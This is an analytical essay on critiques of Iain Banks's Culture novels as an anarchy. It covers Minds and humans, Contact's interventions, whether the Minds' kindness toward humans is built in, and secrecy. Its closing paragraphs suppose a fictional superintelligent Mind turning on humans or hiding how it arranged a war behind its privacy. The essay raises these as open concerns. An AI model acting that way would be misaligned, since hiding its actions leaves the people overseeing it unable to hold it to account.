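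Gillis first complains that the gap between Minds, drones and humans is hierarchical because there is nothing in between. He finds it unbelievable that trillions of people with almost unlimited technology would include hardly anyone trying to become a Mind. Defenders can partly answer this from Banks's essay, which says that some people have their personalities copied into AIs when they die, and that in some past ages humans merged with machines much more closely. The people of the novels have gone back, "probably temporarily", to a more traditional kind of body. If so, the gap reflects what people currently prefer. But an AI with a human personality isn't necessarily a Mind, and Banks does not say whether a human who asked to become one would get any help.

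Gillis is also puzzled that so few citizens set out to change the galaxy on their own. Even the Elench, an offshoot of the Culture devoted to changing itself through new experiences, mostly travel as passengers on intelligent ships. Gillis blames complacency, and complains that citizens rely on the Minds for anything complicated. This reliance is a mild form of the helplessness that Bakunin feared expert rulers would cause, though nothing suggests that the Minds planned it.

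But complacency may not be the whole explanation. Contact may follow a would-be emperor to a backward planet, but it might also follow someone with kinder intentions. The sociologist Max Weber defined a state by its successful claim to a monopoly of legitimate force within a territory, and Contact comes close to having a monopoly on interfering in other societies. Its defenders can say that anyone may protect the weak from a bully, but in practice Contact decides who counts as a bully.

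Gillis is most annoyed that everything depends on the Minds' built-in liking for humans. He writes that the Culture's anarchy works because its most able citizens "have yet to kill the ...", and he would prefer Minds that had reasoned their way to being good. Boris the Brave argues that cleverness alone cannot explain why the Minds aren't cruel, though the novels sometimes suggest it does. Other superintelligences in the novels do not share the Minds' values.

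In his essay, Banks does not list a fondness for humans among the things that designers give a Mind, but he thinks AIs might agree to help the civilisation that made them, and that their design could make this more likely. Gillis may therefore be right that the Minds' kindness is partly built in. It isn't obvious why this should matter, since most parents' love for their children is also partly built in and nobody calls that love a policeman in their heads.

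Anarchists have also relied on inborn tendencies. As Norman recalls, the Russian anarchist Peter Kropotkin argued that humans evolved to support one another, and that this "mutual aid" is part of their nature. If a human anarchy can rest on an inherited tendency to cooperate, having such a tendency hardly disqualifies a Mind from belonging to an anarchy. But humans cannot restrain a Mind that turns on them, as a village can restrain a violent neighbour. Defenders can therefore explain why the Minds' affection is genuine, but not what would protect humans if it ended.

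They say least about secrecy. Gillis complains that the Culture's people pass the time in spiteful little intrigues because information is the only thing still scarce. Some of this secrecy is harmless, since people are entitled to private lives. Gillis prefers the Grey Area, a ship that reads minds, but it dominates its victims thoroughly.

But privacy works differently when the citizens who run things are Minds. Norman quotes a passage from *The Player of Games* in which the Culture has "theoretical total freedom of information; the catch was that consciousness was private". Whatever a Mind knows counts as part of its being, as sacrosanct as the contents of a human brain. In a human government, a minister's thoughts are private, but the files belong to the office, and a court or a later government can open them. A Mind has no files separate from its thoughts, so the rule that stops the Hub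 from reading a citizen's mind would also protect a plotting Mind's memory of how it arranged a war.
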